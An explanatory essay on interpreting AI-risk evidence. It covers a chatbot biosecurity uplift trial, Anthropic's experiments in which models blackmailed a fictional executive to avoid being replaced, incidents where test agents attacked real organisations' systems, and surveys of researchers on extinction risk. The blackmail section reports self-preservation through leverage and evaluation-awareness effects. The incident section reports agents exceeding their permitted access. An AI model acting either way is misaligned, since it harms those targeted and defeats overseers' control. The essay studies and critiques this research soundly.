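A good written answer does not show that someone could do the laboratory work. Hong and colleagues tested this directly in a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts, in the summer of 2025. Their 153 participants were mostly undergraduates, and none had more than two weeks of hands-on experience in the relevant techniques. The researchers randomly assigned 77 to use the internet and leading chatbots from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and the other 76 to use the internet with AI tools blocked. Everyone first received four hours of training in using chatbots. The chatbots ran without the safety classifiers that normally screen for dangerous requests.

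Over 39 four-hour sessions, the participants worked alone on five tasks that together model the production of a virus from its genetic sequence. None of the tasks involved a disease-causing virus. The researchers set goals but gave no instructions, so participants had to find a method and pick the right materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. The preregistered main outcome was success in all three core tasks. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group each sample came from.

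Four people with chatbots (5.2%) and five without them (6.6%) succeeded. The chatbot group did better on most other measures. Its success rate was higher in four of the five individual tasks, and more of its members reached 21 of the 22 intermediate steps tracked. The clearest gain was in growing cells, where 68.8% of the chatbot group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the other group, and the chatbot group succeeded about six days sooner on average.

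The gap in cell growing was not quite significant (P = 0.059), but it was significant among the 128 participants who attended nearly every session, at 79.7% against 62.5% (P = 0.025). Hong and colleagues did not correct for testing several tasks, reasoning that each measures a separate skill. A correction like OpenAI's, spread over the four individual tasks after the first, would lower the threshold to 0.0125, and this result would no longer be significant. Under Hong and colleagues' approach, OpenAI's gain in total accuracy would have been significant. Two reports can thus reach different conclusions about "significance" because their authors set different thresholds.

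Participants' experience suggests why the benefit was small. The chatbots were good at step-by-step instructions but often gave wrong answers on a core task that required analysing genetic sequences, and a novice may not notice these errors. People who used the chatbots more did not clearly do better at growing cells. Both groups named YouTube as the most helpful resource, and between the second and eighth weeks, chatbot users became less convinced that AI was helping them.

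### How to read 5.2% against 6.6%

The chatbot group's success rate was 1.4 percentage points lower than the other group's. Two more successes would have put the chatbot group ahead, at 7.8%. The result is easy to summarize as AI not helping, or even as AI making people slightly worse, but the difference between those two summaries depends on only a few people's results.

An interval shows how far the true difference might be from the one observed. The quick way to work it out starts from the standard error, the typical size of the luck in the result:

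√(0.052 × 0.948 ÷ 77 + 0.066 × 0.934 ÷ 76) ≈ 0.038, or 3.8 percentage points

Going 1.96 standard errors either side of −1.4 gives a 95% interval from about −8.8 to +6.1 points. This method is unreliable when so few people succeed. Hong and colleagues used a method that handles small counts better, which gives −9.9 to +6.9 points.

Zero effect is well within this interval. So is a gain of 6.9 points, which would raise the internet group's 6.6% success rate to 13.5%, roughly doubling the number of successful novices. The trial therefore does not rule out a moderate benefit, no effect or a lower success rate. A drop of 9.9 points, the lower end of the interval, is possible even though only 6.6% of the internet group succeeded, because the group's true success rate is uncertain and could be well above 6.6%.

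The trial can rule out some larger effects. Hong and colleagues planned it on the assumption that chatbots would raise success from 18.8% to 40.4%, a gain of 21.6 points. Subject experts and practised forecasters had predicted a rise from 12% to 27%. Both gains are far outside the interval for the percentage-point difference. But each is also a little more than a doubling, and the trial can't rule out a doubling. The chatbot group's success rate was 0.79 times the other group's, with an interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The experts were wrong about how many novices would succeed, with or without AI, but they may still have been right about how much AI multiplies that number.

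Novices found growing cells easier than Hong and colleagues had expected, but the other two core tasks were much harder. So few people completed all three that the trial had low statistical power, meaning it had little chance of detecting a real effect. Hong and colleagues calculate that if chatbots doubled the odds of completing the core tasks, a trial like theirs would detect the effect only about 36% of the time.

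To get more from the data, they later combined all five tasks in a statistical model that allowed for differences in difficulty and in individual skill. It estimates that a chatbot multiplies the chance of success on a "typical" task by 1.42. If 10 in 100 novices would succeed with the internet alone, about 14 would with AI. The interval runs from 0.74 to 2.62, so this estimate is also consistent with no benefit, although the model puts the probability of some benefit at 85.5%. (That both intervals end at 2.62 is a coincidence, and one likely to confuse anybody comparing summaries.)

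For the three core tasks, the same model gives a ratio of 1.32, compared with a raw ratio of 0.79. A reporter could therefore write from the same paper that AI cut novices' success by a fifth or that it raised it by a third. The lower figure uses only the nine people who completed the core tasks. The higher one also draws on everyone's performance in each task, which makes it more informative but more dependent on the model's assumptions. Hong and colleagues chose this analysis after the trial, knowing that few people had finished. The analysis deserves some weight, but less than a clear result on the main outcome would have.

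The abstract is mostly fair. It gives the 5.2% and 6.6% figures along with the estimate of about 1.4 times for a typical task, and concludes that mid-2025 chatbots "did not substantially increase" completion but were associated with a modest benefit. That conclusion is a little too confident, because the main result allows for a doubling, which would be substantial. The discussion uses the stronger wording "did not improve", then warns in the same sentence that few people succeeded in either group. Someone who summarises only the first half of that sentence will report that AI does not help.

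### Why experts can warn about uplift after a null result

In June 2025, a week before the laboratory trial began, Fortune (2025) reported OpenAI's warning that its next generation of models could significantly raise the risk of biological weapons, particularly when used by people with little scientific training. The head of OpenAI's safety systems expected some successors of its model o3 to reach the company's "high" risk level. The warning looks like a failed prediction when set beside "5.2% against 6.6%".

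The two statements mostly concern different models. The trial began with o3 and other models of that generation, and participants got access to GPT-5 only on 7 August, about two weeks before the end. The warning was also about what might happen. To contradict it, a trial would have to test the models it concerned and show that any benefit was too small to matter. Hong and colleagues' interval is too wide to show this even for the models they tested, and they caution against using their result as an estimate of the worst case.

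A developer also has to choose its safeguards before the evidence is complete. OpenAI has written that it is not acceptable to wait for a biological attack before deciding how strong they should be. Waiting for a significant trial result is risky too. If AI had in fact doubled novices' odds, a trial the size of Hong and colleagues' would still fail to produce a significant result nearly two times in three. Someone can therefore accept every number in the trial and still want strict safeguards. A report that "experts warn of uplift" also shouldn't count as evidence that anyone has observed uplift, and a company that warns about its own next product may have mixed motives.

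High scores on knowledge tests give the warnings some support. Leading models outperform experts on questions about biology and laboratory troubleshooting, and Hong and colleagues cite early-2026 system cards (the safety reports developers publish with their models) from Anthropic and OpenAI among their examples of strong performance. Yet the Virology Capabilities Test leaves out explicitly hazardous material, and the *Beam Model Technical Report* acknowledges that it does not measure the ability to carry out biological misuse from start to finish. The questions also come from experts, so a model can score well and still be of little use to a beginner who asks the wrong question or can't recognise a bad answer.

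Even test scores need to be reported with their conditions. "The model beat the experts" may be true in both of the following cases, but the experts and the model did not answer the same set of questions. The report on Beam covers only the 107 of 279 questions that can be answered without images. On a second test, about human pathogens, the experts' score comes from sets of questions matched to each expert, while the models' scores cover the whole test.

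### What remains open

Most of these conflicts disappear once readers know who used which model for what task. A 2023 chatbot could produce alarming text without improving a team's attack plan. A 2025 model could outscore virologists on written questions while novices who used similar models struggled with laboratory work. RAND's titles from January 2024 and December 2025 refer to models about two years apart, so the later one does not mean the earlier one was wrong.

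Brent and McKelvey do raise a dispute about tacit knowledge that a date can't settle. Tacit knowledge is skill that people acquire by practice and find hard to write down, and many safety assessments treat it as a barrier that chatbots cannot remove. Brent and McKelvey think this is falsely reassuring, and point to a Norwegian ultranationalist who managed the complex chemistry needed to build a bomb. One case in chemistry shows that a determined amateur can sometimes succeed, but not how often, or whether the same is true of biology. Hong and colleagues' results give some support to both sides. More than half of the internet-only group learned to grow cells, a task that was supposed to depend on tacit knowledge, but very few people in either group finished the whole core sequence.

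The largest open question is whether 2026 models help novices in the laboratory. No comparable trial with them seems to have been published. Newer models may make fewer of the errors that held participants back in 2025, and people are getting more practice with chatbots. But the 2025 models also had excellent test scores, and little of that performance carried over to laboratory work.

Repeating the same trial might not settle whether chatbots help. If 6.6% of novices again succeeded with the internet alone, researchers would need roughly 250 people in each group, more than three times as many as Hong and colleagues had, for an 80% chance of detecting a doubling of that rate. Hong and colleagues suggest giving participants more time, which could let more of them finish and make a smaller trial informative.

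## Blackmail experiments: what a model can do and what it usually does

When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it reported that the model had often tried to blackmail an engineer in a fictional test. A year later, it reported that its newer models never did so on this test, and that text portraying AI as evil had probably contributed to the earlier behaviour. A reader of the coverage could conclude that AI blackmails people, that the problem is solved, or that science fiction caused the blackmail.

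Anthropic first reported the blackmail in its *System Card* (2025) for Opus 4 and Sonnet 4. Willison, in *Agentic Misalignment*, called it one of the card's most entertaining details and was not surprised by the media attention. In June 2025, Anthropic followed up with a study of 16 models from several developers and released the code. Most of the figures people quote come from that study.

### How the scenario closed off the alternatives

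Each model played "Alex", an AI agent that oversaw email at a fictional company and could send messages without human approval. In the main version, its instructions gave it the goal of serving American interests. Alex then learned from the company's emails that the new leadership preferred a global strategy, and that an executive called Kyle Johnson would replace Alex later that day with a system that had the opposite goal. It also learned that Johnson was having an affair.

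A human employee in that position could complain to somebody, but the researchers wrote the emails to suggest that this would fail: colleagues had already tried to change Johnson's mind, the chief executive and the board could not be reached, and the people next in line for his job agreed with him. The researchers also kept revising the prompts to make two Claude models, Sonnet 3.6 and Opus 4, more likely to misbehave, though they never told a model to blackmail anyone.

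Anthropic gave the model a narrow choice to push bad behaviour into one category, which is easier to count and to compare between models. But the count is weak evidence of how an agent would behave in an ordinary office, where it can nearly always do something else. Anthropic also admits that putting all the important facts side by side may have hinted that the model should use them.

The researchers ran each version 100 times per model. The table shows how often some of the models resorted to blackmail.

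| Model | Goal conflict and replacement | Replacement only | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 96% | 86% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 95% | 78% | 0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 80% | 0% | 0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 79% | 66% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 79% | 25% | 0% |
| GPT-4o | 15% | 0% | 0% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0% | 0% | 0% |

In the "replacement only" version, the model had no assigned goal and the emails said that its successor would have the same priorities. GPT-4.1's blackmail rate fell from 80% to zero, so its blackmail seems to have depended on the conflict over goals, while Opus 4's mostly did not. When the researchers added three rules to the instructions, including one against using personal affairs as leverage, Opus 4's rate in the main version fell from 96% but was still 37%.

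The models may have behaved this way only because they recognised a test. To check, the researchers asked Opus 4 to work out, before acting, whether it was in an evaluation or in real use. It wrote that the situation was real in 21.4% of 500 runs and that it was a test in 64.8%. It used blackmail in 55.1% of the runs it had called real and 6.5% of those it had called a test.

Anthropic suggests that its experiments may therefore underestimate the behaviour in more realistic settings. That is possible, but the "real" label came from the same reasoning that led to the model's decision, not from random assignment. A run already heading towards blackmail may have been more likely to produce that label. Anthropic also warns that a model's written reasoning may not reflect what drives its behaviour.

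The same figures also show that asking Opus 4 to consider whether it was being tested prevented most of the blackmail, a result Anthropic does not emphasize. By a rough calculation, the model resorted to blackmail in 16% to 30% of all 500 runs with the added question, depending on what it did in the runs where it gave no verdict. Without the question, the rate was at least 86%.

As of June 2025, Anthropic knew of no such case in real deployments, at its own company or any other. It wrote that the research "in no way suggested that models have a penchant for blackmailing people spontaneously", but it still advised caution about giving models sensitive information with little human oversight.

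### What the headlines kept

Fortune (2025) opened its May story by reporting that one of Anthropic's models "often resorts to blackmail when threatened with being replaced", and explained in the next paragraph that the scenario was fictional. In its June story on the 16-model study, Fortune added that Anthropic had set up the tests to force the model's choice. A reader who finished both stories would have had a fair idea of what happened.

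The Jerusalem Post reported blackmail and other misconduct "in as many as 96% of tested scenarios", but Anthropic's 96% was the share of runs of a single scenario. The Post's version would mean that Opus 4 misbehaved in nearly every situation the researchers tried, yet it never did in the versions without a threat or a goal conflict.

The coverage split further in May 2026, when Anthropic announced that it had found the cause of the blackmail and that newer models no longer did it. Felton (2026), in *Anthropic Thinks Their Chatbot Chooses Evil*, used the present tense in the headline, although the current models had scored zero. The full headline of heise online's *Anthropic finds answer* offered an explanation of why Claude had "blackmailed software developers", without indicating that the developers were fictional. The article called the problem "now considered solved". Gulf News' *Claude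 blackmail threats linked to 'evil AI' narratives online, Anthropic says* reported that the behaviour was "fully removed" from newer models. Readers of Felton's headline and of Gulf News would disagree about whether the danger was current, although both reports were based on the same announcement.

Three short versions of the story are in circulation, and they are compatible once their conditions return.

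| Short version | With its conditions | What would contradict it |
|---|---|---|
| Models blackmailed people | In June 2025, 15 of 16 models did so in at least some runs of a fictional scenario with few alternatives | Evidence that the runs did not happen as reported |
| Newer models do not | Claude models from Haiku 4.5 on have not done so in Anthropic's evaluation | One run of that evaluation in which a newer Claude model did |
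| Ordinary users never saw it | In June 2025, Anthropic knew of no case in real use | A real case that Anthropic already knew about |

The last of these is the weakest, because a company can only report the cases it hears about. It also covers only the period before June 2025.

### Why the score fell to zero

Anthropic's public account, *Teaching Claude why*, reports that every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has had a perfect score on the blackmail evaluation. The technical version, *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026), shows why a perfect score should be interpreted carefully.

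Researchers first trained a model on about 10,000 examples of an AI refusing to misbehave in situations similar to the tests. This lowered the rate of bad behaviour only from 22% to 15% across three tests (blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime). When the examples also included reasoning about ethics and values, the rate fell to about 3%. Training on a much smaller set of conversations in which an AI advises a user about an ethical dilemma worked just as well, even though those conversations look nothing like the tests.

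Training a model on near-copies of a test can improve its score without improving its behaviour elsewhere. Sonnet 4.5 got close to zero on blackmail that way, but in situations unlike its training it misbehaved far more often than later models such as Opus 4.5. Kutasov and colleagues call such training risky because it makes misbehaviour harder to detect without making it much rarer. Haiku 4.5, the first model with a perfect score, also had this training. Kutasov and colleagues say no other released models did, so the later perfect scores are better evidence of real improvement. But those scores come from one family of tests, and the scenario has been public since 2025, so newer models may have been trained on descriptions of it.

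The explanation about evil AI has two parts, but most headlines included only one. Kutasov and colleagues think the main problem was a gap in safety training. At the time of Claude 4, nearly all of that training took place in ordinary chat, with no emails to send or tools to use. In situations that training had not covered, the model fell back on what it had learned from its initial training text about how an AI would behave in such a story. The researchers think it "most likely" learned this from science fiction.

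In a post on X, Anthropic wrote that it believed the behaviour originally came from internet text that portrays AI as evil and self-preserving. Leistner (2026), in *Anthropic says ‘evil AI’ stories were responsible for Claude’s blackmail attempts*, presented this belief as a finding, though the headline attributed it to Anthropic. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude learned to blackmail by reading stories about evil AI* (2026) did much the same in its headline, but its opening sentences use the word "fictional" three times, which makes clear that the setting was invented.

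The evidence for the fiction theory is indirect. Sonnet 4 behaved worse in a related test when the AI character had a name other than Claude, which suggests that the safety training was partly tied to the name. Training on a large set of documents about Claude's principles, combined with stories about well-behaved AIs, cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. But such stories could help even if fiction about badly behaved AIs did not cause the blackmail, and the original result stands whatever the cause.

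### Does the exaggeration begin in the research?

Some critics think the problem starts before the headlines, with the experiments themselves. Summerfield and colleagues, whose review of scheming research came out a month after the 16-model study, compare the field with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes sign language. Researchers were excited when a chimpanzee called Washoe signed "water bird" on first seeing a swan. That excitement ended after the psychologist Herb Terrace recorded every exchange with his own chimpanzee, Nim, and found that the trainers had been unconsciously cueing the signs.

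In their view, the blackmail scenario also cues the model, because it rules out other ways of meeting the goal and puts the model under strong pressure. It therefore shows that a model can produce blackmail but reveals little about how likely it is to do so in a less contrived setting. They suspect that menacing cover stories are a large part of why such results seem alarming. If a model were instructed to recommend one dessert and then learned that another was better, it might alternate between the two, and nobody would consider that dangerous.

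They also object to words that imply beliefs and desires, and quote Anthropic's statement that models were "willing to intentionally take potentially harmful actions in pursuit of their goals". They point out that an actor's convincing performance as a gangster tells us nothing about what he would do offstage.

The blackmail study stands up to some of these objections. A result that recurs in 96 of 100 runs is more than an anecdote, and the versions without a threat or goal conflict serve as a control, showing that the models did not blackmail just anyone whose secrets they found. Opus 4 was not simply following instructions in the "replacement only" version, since it had no goal to pursue there. The objection that the models were acting out a role is harder to answer. Kutasov and colleagues at Anthropic now think that Claude treated the prompt as the start of a dramatic story, which is close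 to what Summerfield and colleagues proposed. Even if they are right, an agent with a working email account could do real damage while playing a role.

Anthropic's presentation made the results somewhat easier to exaggerate. The first chart in its post shows five models, all with blackmail rates of 79% or more. The chart of all 16 models comes much later, and four of them have rates of 15% or less. Anthropic also wrote that models "consistently chose harm over failure", which is a poor description of GPT-4o or Llama 4 Maverick in this test.

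The mental-state language may matter less to the public than its critics fear. In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) had several hundred American adults read explanatory articles about AI, worded either in human terms or in plainer technical ones. The wording made little or no difference to most of the opinions measured. Another 97 people read texts about AI's dangers, and afterwards they viewed AI's effect on society more negatively and had less confidence in safety testing. Their worry about losing control of AI did not clearly change. The articles in the wording comparison were neutral explainers, so the experiment doesn't show whether "Claude chose blackmail" affects people differently from "Claude produced a blackmail message".

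Milton Mueller of the Internet Governance Project goes further than Summerfield and colleagues. He wrote in February 2026 that evidence of AI autonomy disappears once researchers disclose the training and instructions. He argues that researchers who look only for danger will find it, and that such findings keep the field funded and in the news. He would rename the field "software liability research" and have it study how particular products fail and who should pay.

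The Wall Street Journal ran a story about an AI agent that had "bullied" an engineer, Scott Shambaugh, after he rejected its code. Mueller responded by asking which model it was, whether the setting was real or simulated, and whether a human had told it to react angrily. A full statement of a finding must answer nearly the same questions, and reporters would do well to ask them.

But disclosure doesn't always have the effect that Mueller describes. Anthropic published its full blackmail prompts, and readers can see that nobody told the models to do the harmful things most of them did. Disclosure does remove the impression that the models acted without provocation. Mueller also wondered whether the Shambaugh case was a laboratory experiment. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) treats it as a real incident, in which an autonomous agent published a personal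 attack to pressure a volunteer into accepting its code. Lynch led the blackmail study, so he is hardly neutral, and the paper's brief account doesn't establish how much the agent's owner had told it to do.

The researchers' main defence is that they claimed only that such behaviour is possible. Anthropic wrote that it "showed that these behaviors are possibilities" but did not expect such scenarios to be common. A test of whether something can happen should make it easy to happen, and a developer would rather learn of a weakness this way than from a customer. Lynch and colleagues say much the same of their later simulations. They also warn against using the rates to rank models, because they had tailored the scenarios to some models more than others.

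Summerfield and colleagues accept that striking examples can point to worst cases, but they argue that a tennis player who wrongly calls one ball out may be a cheat or may have made a mistake, and we can only tell which from a repeated pattern. The blackmail study found a repeated pattern, but only within variations on one story. Its examples therefore support the claim that models can resort to blackmail, but not Anthropic's broader suggestion that similar results across developers point to "a more fundamental risk". That would need evidence from many different situations, preferably including some that nobody designed to produce bad behaviour.

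### Real systems, July to September 2026

Some of that evidence was unplanned. On 30 July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems during tests of their hacking ability. OpenAI had recently made a similar disclosure about its own agents and Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reported both cases as part of the same problem.

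In September, Anthropic published a longer assessment that added a fourth incident, from January. In every case, the model was told to retrieve hidden information from a fictional target and that it had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the connection open. Mythos 5 published a malicious software package, which 15 real systems installed. Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared its name with the fictional target. An internal research model broke into outsiders' accounts and stopped when it recognised that they were real. An early version of Opus 4.6 broke into third parties' systems.

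Anthropic's July and September accounts of the first three incidents strictly contradict each other, because they describe the same models in the same runs. In July, Anthropic called the incidents closer to operational failures and wrote that Claude appeared to have attacked real targets because it believed they were part of a simulation. By September, it had concluded that the models' reasoning was biased towards that view despite considerable evidence against it. When researchers reran parts of the Mythos 5 incident with clearer signs that the systems were real, the model mostly continued and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic now regrets making strong claims about Claude's beliefs based on what Claude said it believed.

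The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts* covered the September assessment but still gave the July explanation, that the environment had misled the model "and the model believed it". Summerfield and colleagues had warned against taking a model's written reasoning literally. They worried that researchers would make AI look more sinister than it is, but here the same mistake made the incidents look more innocent.

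These events show that AI agents also take harmful actions nobody asked for outside fictional office scenarios. They also make it harder to treat solving the blackmail problem as a sign of general safety. When Anthropic announced its perfect scores in May 2026, at least two of the incidents had already happened, and nobody at the company had found them. Its pre-release tests had not warned of misbehaviour this serious either.

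Mueller's argument is also weaker, though part of it still holds. The disclosed instructions explain much of what happened, because they called for an attack, didn't specify which systems were off limits, and were wrong about the internet. Anthropic believes none of this would have happened if people had configured the tests properly. But the instructions can't fully explain why Opus 4.7, after recognising that its target was a real company, attacked it without checking whether it was allowed to.

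The incidents give the blackmail study only limited support. Nobody had threatened to replace these models, and Anthropic found no goals beyond the assigned task, no attempts to evade oversight and no coordination between agents. The models recklessly pursued what they had been told to do, which is a different failure from blackmailing an executive to avoid replacement. Anthropic calls the incidents serious, which is compatible with its view that the behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody is asking Claude to attack anything.

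The incidents do not provide a rate either. The four cases involved seven runs, and Anthropic eventually searched about 481 million transcripts. In most of those transcripts, the model probably had no chance to reach an outside system, so a summary that counted them all and put the risk at one in 69 million would probably understate it. In a simulated version of the Mythos 5 case, that model took a severely harmful action in roughly 80% of runs, compared with about 30% for the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. Those figures would overstate the general risk, because the researchers built the simulation to resemble a case that had already gone wrong.

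Nearly all of this evidence comes from the company that made the models. Anthropic has published the Mythos 5 transcript so that others can check its interpretation. METR, an independent organisation that tests AI models, has agreed to investigate all four incidents, with access to staff and to transcripts from outside the period when the incidents occurred.

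## Surveys of AI researchers: the chance of extinction and the greatest worry

Reports of what AI researchers believe can seem to conflict, just as reports of what AI models do can. In January 2024, news sites reported that researchers saw a 5% chance of AI wiping out humanity. A team at University College London later found that only 3% of AI researchers named existential risk as their greatest worry. The first figure is a probability and the second is a share of people, so readers can't infer much about one from the other. The findings can seem to conflict because researchers sound alarmed in the first and calm in the second.

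### Where the 5% came from

AI Impacts, a research project that studies the future of AI, has surveyed AI researchers four times since 2016. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) describes the 2023 round. The team emailed about 20,000 people who had published the year before at any of six leading AI conferences and journals. The invitation described the topic as the future of AI progress and did not mention risk, and respondents could claim $50. The team received responses from 2,778 people, or 15% of those with working addresses.

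Each respondent saw one of three questions about the probability of "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The questions differed in the cause or the time limit.

| Cause in the question | Time limit | Answers | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "future AI advances" | None | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
| "human inability to control future advanced AI systems" | None | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |
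| "future AI advances" | 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |

The median is the middle answer, so a median of 5% means at least half the respondents gave 5% or more. The means are much higher because a minority gave very large numbers. A reporter could therefore have cited the same survey for a headline figure of 5%, 10%, 16% or 19%.

Gizmodo's *Researchers Say There's a 5% Chance That AI Will Cause Human Extinction* presented widely varying opinions as a single shared estimate and left out disempowerment. Its opening sentence gave 5% as the chance that AI would become "uncontrollable" and wipe out humanity. The closest survey question was the one about control, where the median was 10%. TIME was more careful, reporting that a majority saw at least a 5% chance of extinction "or similarly severe outcomes". AI Impacts used similar wording in its own short summary.

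Even the careful versions leave some doubt about what respondents meant. Katja Grace, who leads AI Impacts, accepts in a reply to critics that calling the result a "risk of extinction" can mislead. Grace (2025) explains in *FAQ* that some respondents wrote about outcomes other than extinction, and that literal extinction may account for only a small share of the probability they gave.

### Where the 3% came from

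O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026), in *What are AI researchers worried about?*, surveyed a broader group. They drew their sample from people who had posted AI papers to a large online repository since 2020, including scientists who apply AI in other fields and social scientists who study it. In June and July 2024 they emailed 99,516 of these people, chosen at random, and offered no payment. Of those, 7,595 started the survey and 5,318 finished it, and the team analysed 4,260 responses.

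One open-ended question, "What one thing most worries you about AI?", received answers from 3,718 people. A researcher sorted a tenth of the answers into draft categories. The team refined these into 51 codes and gave each answer up to three. The most common worries were malicious use (10.6%), misuse (9.9%) and misinformation (8.8%). Existential risk came to 3.4%, rounded to 3% in the abstract.

That figure depends on how the team divided answers into codes. It had separate codes for "Alignment and control" (4.0%), the worry that AI won't share human values or stay under human control, and for disempowerment (1.0%). AI Impacts had asked about extinction and disempowerment in the same question. Together, the three London codes account for at most 8.4%, and possibly as little as 4.0%, because a single answer could have all three.

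The higher total would include people who were not thinking of a catastrophe. One answer under alignment is about making high-stakes decisions with AI that may not serve our interests, which could describe a bank's lending software. But some answers under "malicious use" may have been about engineered pandemics. The 3.4% is a fair count of one code, but not of everyone whose greatest worry is an AI catastrophe. Even at 8.4%, these worries would rank behind malicious use, misuse and misinformation.

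A low percentage also means less when answers are spread across 51 codes and the most common code has under 11%. "Only 3% name existential risk" would be more striking if half the respondents had named the same other worry.

O'Donovan and colleagues conclude that researchers tend to see AI as "normal technology" rather than as potential superintelligence. Their question about what worries researchers most can't support that conclusion, because it doesn't measure what researchers think AI could become. In the same survey, 51% agreed that artificial general intelligence (AGI), usually understood as AI that matches people at most intellectual tasks, is inevitable.

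### One hundred researchers

Suppose that 100 researchers take both surveys and answer like this:

| Researchers | Chance they give to extinction or similar | Greatest worry |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 5% or more | Extinction or similar |
| 47 | 5% or more | Something else |
| 50 | Below 5% | Something else |

Two pollsters can survey the same 100 AI researchers and correctly report that half see at least a 5% chance of extinction or something like it, and that only 3% name it as their greatest worry. The figures differ because one pollster asked for a probability and the other asked for the greatest worry.

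Both findings can be true because of the 47 researchers who give extinction at least a 5% chance but worry more about something else. The London survey would have contradicted AI Impacts if it had found that only 3% of researchers considered extinction at all likely, but it did not ask them how likely they thought extinction was.

These 47 researchers may still seem odd, because someone who ranked worries purely by expected deaths would multiply 5% by eight billion people, get 400 million, and name extinction. But most people don't worry that way, and misinformation is already here, while extinction is hard to picture and may be a century away. Some of the 5% also covers disempowerment in which nobody dies. Respondents may also have typed "5%" just to mean "unlikely", without taking the number seriously, and neither survey can rule that out.

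### People who answered both kinds of question

The example shows only that the two headlines can describe the same people. AI Impacts' own survey is better evidence that they do. Grace and colleagues asked 1,345 of their respondents how much concern 11 possible developments deserved over the next 30 years. The spread of false information ranked highest, with 86% saying it deserved substantial or extreme concern, followed by the manipulation of public opinion at 79%. So a news story about the survey behind the 5% figure could fairly have led with deepfakes. However, respondents could rate every item as extremely concerning, so they were not choosing a single greatest worry.

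The surveys also found similar optimism. In the AI Impacts survey, 68% of respondents thought that AI able to outperform people at every task was more likely to turn out well than badly, yet almost half of these optimists gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5% chance. In the London survey, 87% thought AI's benefits outweighed or balanced its risks.

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asked 272 experts both kinds of question over several rounds. According to IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn*, the panel judged 18 of 24 risks more than 10% likely to cause a catastrophe by 2030. But when the experts named their top three concerns, the most popular choice, weapons and cyberattacks, got only 26.8%. From the same results, one writer could report that experts expect AI to cause disaster in many ways, and another that they can't agree on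 what to fear.

The panel's 10% is not comparable with AI Impacts' 5%, because a catastrophe in this study could be a million deaths, $100 billion in losses, or severe damage to democracy or privacy, all far short of extinction. Nearly all the panellists had also worked on AI risk for at least two years, so they are not typical AI researchers.

A smaller poll fits the same pattern. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* describes an October 2026 survey in which the news site Cybernews polled 103 researchers. Most thought the main danger was how people might use AI, but 64% also thought it at least somewhat plausible that a self-improving AI system would pose a major risk to humanity within five years.

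### Inevitable, but not by scaling

The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society, surveyed 475 of its members. O'Donovan and colleagues report that 76% thought "scaling up current AI approaches" was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. Scaling means training larger models with more data and computing power. O'Donovan and colleagues do not give the survey's response rate.

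The AAAI result is compatible with the 51% in London who called AGI inevitable, though together they could look like a split in the profession. The London statement mentioned neither a date nor a method, while the AAAI question was about one method. A researcher can think both that AGI will certainly arrive one day and that it will take new ideas. If a single group had given both results, at least 27% of its members would hold both views, because 51% and 76% add up to 127%.

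The AAAI result isn't about danger either. It would be reassuring about extinction only if scaling were the only route to AGI and only AGI could cause a catastrophe, and AAAI's members were not asked whether they accepted either assumption. In the same survey, 77% prioritized designing systems with an acceptable balance of risk and benefit over pursuing AGI directly. A newspaper could present the 76% as experts dismissing the hype and the 77% as experts urging caution.

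### The newer AI Impacts survey

AI Impacts published its fourth survey in September 2026, but the AI researchers had answered it in December 2024. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on a Hungarian news site, the team wrote to 19,874 addresses and received 2,052 responses, or 10%. It analysed 1,580 of these after removing responses from people it had invited by mistake.

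The median answer to the general question about future AI advances doubled from 5% in 2023 to 10%. The headline "Researchers' fear of extinction doubles" would be accurate about the median but would describe the change poorly, because the mean rose only from 16.2% to 18.3%. People tend to answer such questions in round numbers, so the median can jump from 5% to 10% when a few respondents change their minds. With all three versions of the question combined, 51% of respondents answered 10% or more. If only 49% had done so, the combined median would have been below 10%.

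The two most detailed reports of this survey kept the important conditions. Portfolio told readers that the question also covered disempowerment and that the numbers were guesses about an unprecedented event. The Czech site SMARTmania gave the mean, the median, the number of answers and the response rate in a few sentences of *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*.

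AI Impacts also made a small mistake. On its website, *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* describes the survey as the largest of AI researchers "conducted at the time". The same page lists 2,778 respondents for 2023, and the London team had collected its 4,260 responses a few months before. Adding a missing condition would not reconcile the claim with those numbers.

### Does the AI Impacts survey lean towards alarm?

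The researchers themselves set the two surveys against each other. Gizmodo and TIME could not have done so, because they ran their stories before the London team had sent out any invitations. O'Donovan and colleagues write that the framing of the AI Impacts questions undermines the value of the findings, and they offer their own 3% as a corrective to the focus on speculative risks. In October 2025, Grace replied to an earlier version of the London results, which Nature Briefing had covered, and judged the London survey's methods worse than hers in most relevant ways.

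Scientific American had already quoted other critics in an article headlined *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, though the line beneath the headline says only that the survey "may have been" biased. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of AAAI, read the questions and declined to take part because, he said, many came from an "AI-doomer" perspective and some asked people to assume machines would one day outperform humans at everything. Tim van Erven of the University of Amsterdam took part and regretted it, because the questions did not specify how AI would cause extinction. Critics also pointed out that some of AI Impacts' funding came from organisations linked to effective altruism, a movement that treats AI as a leading threat to humanity.

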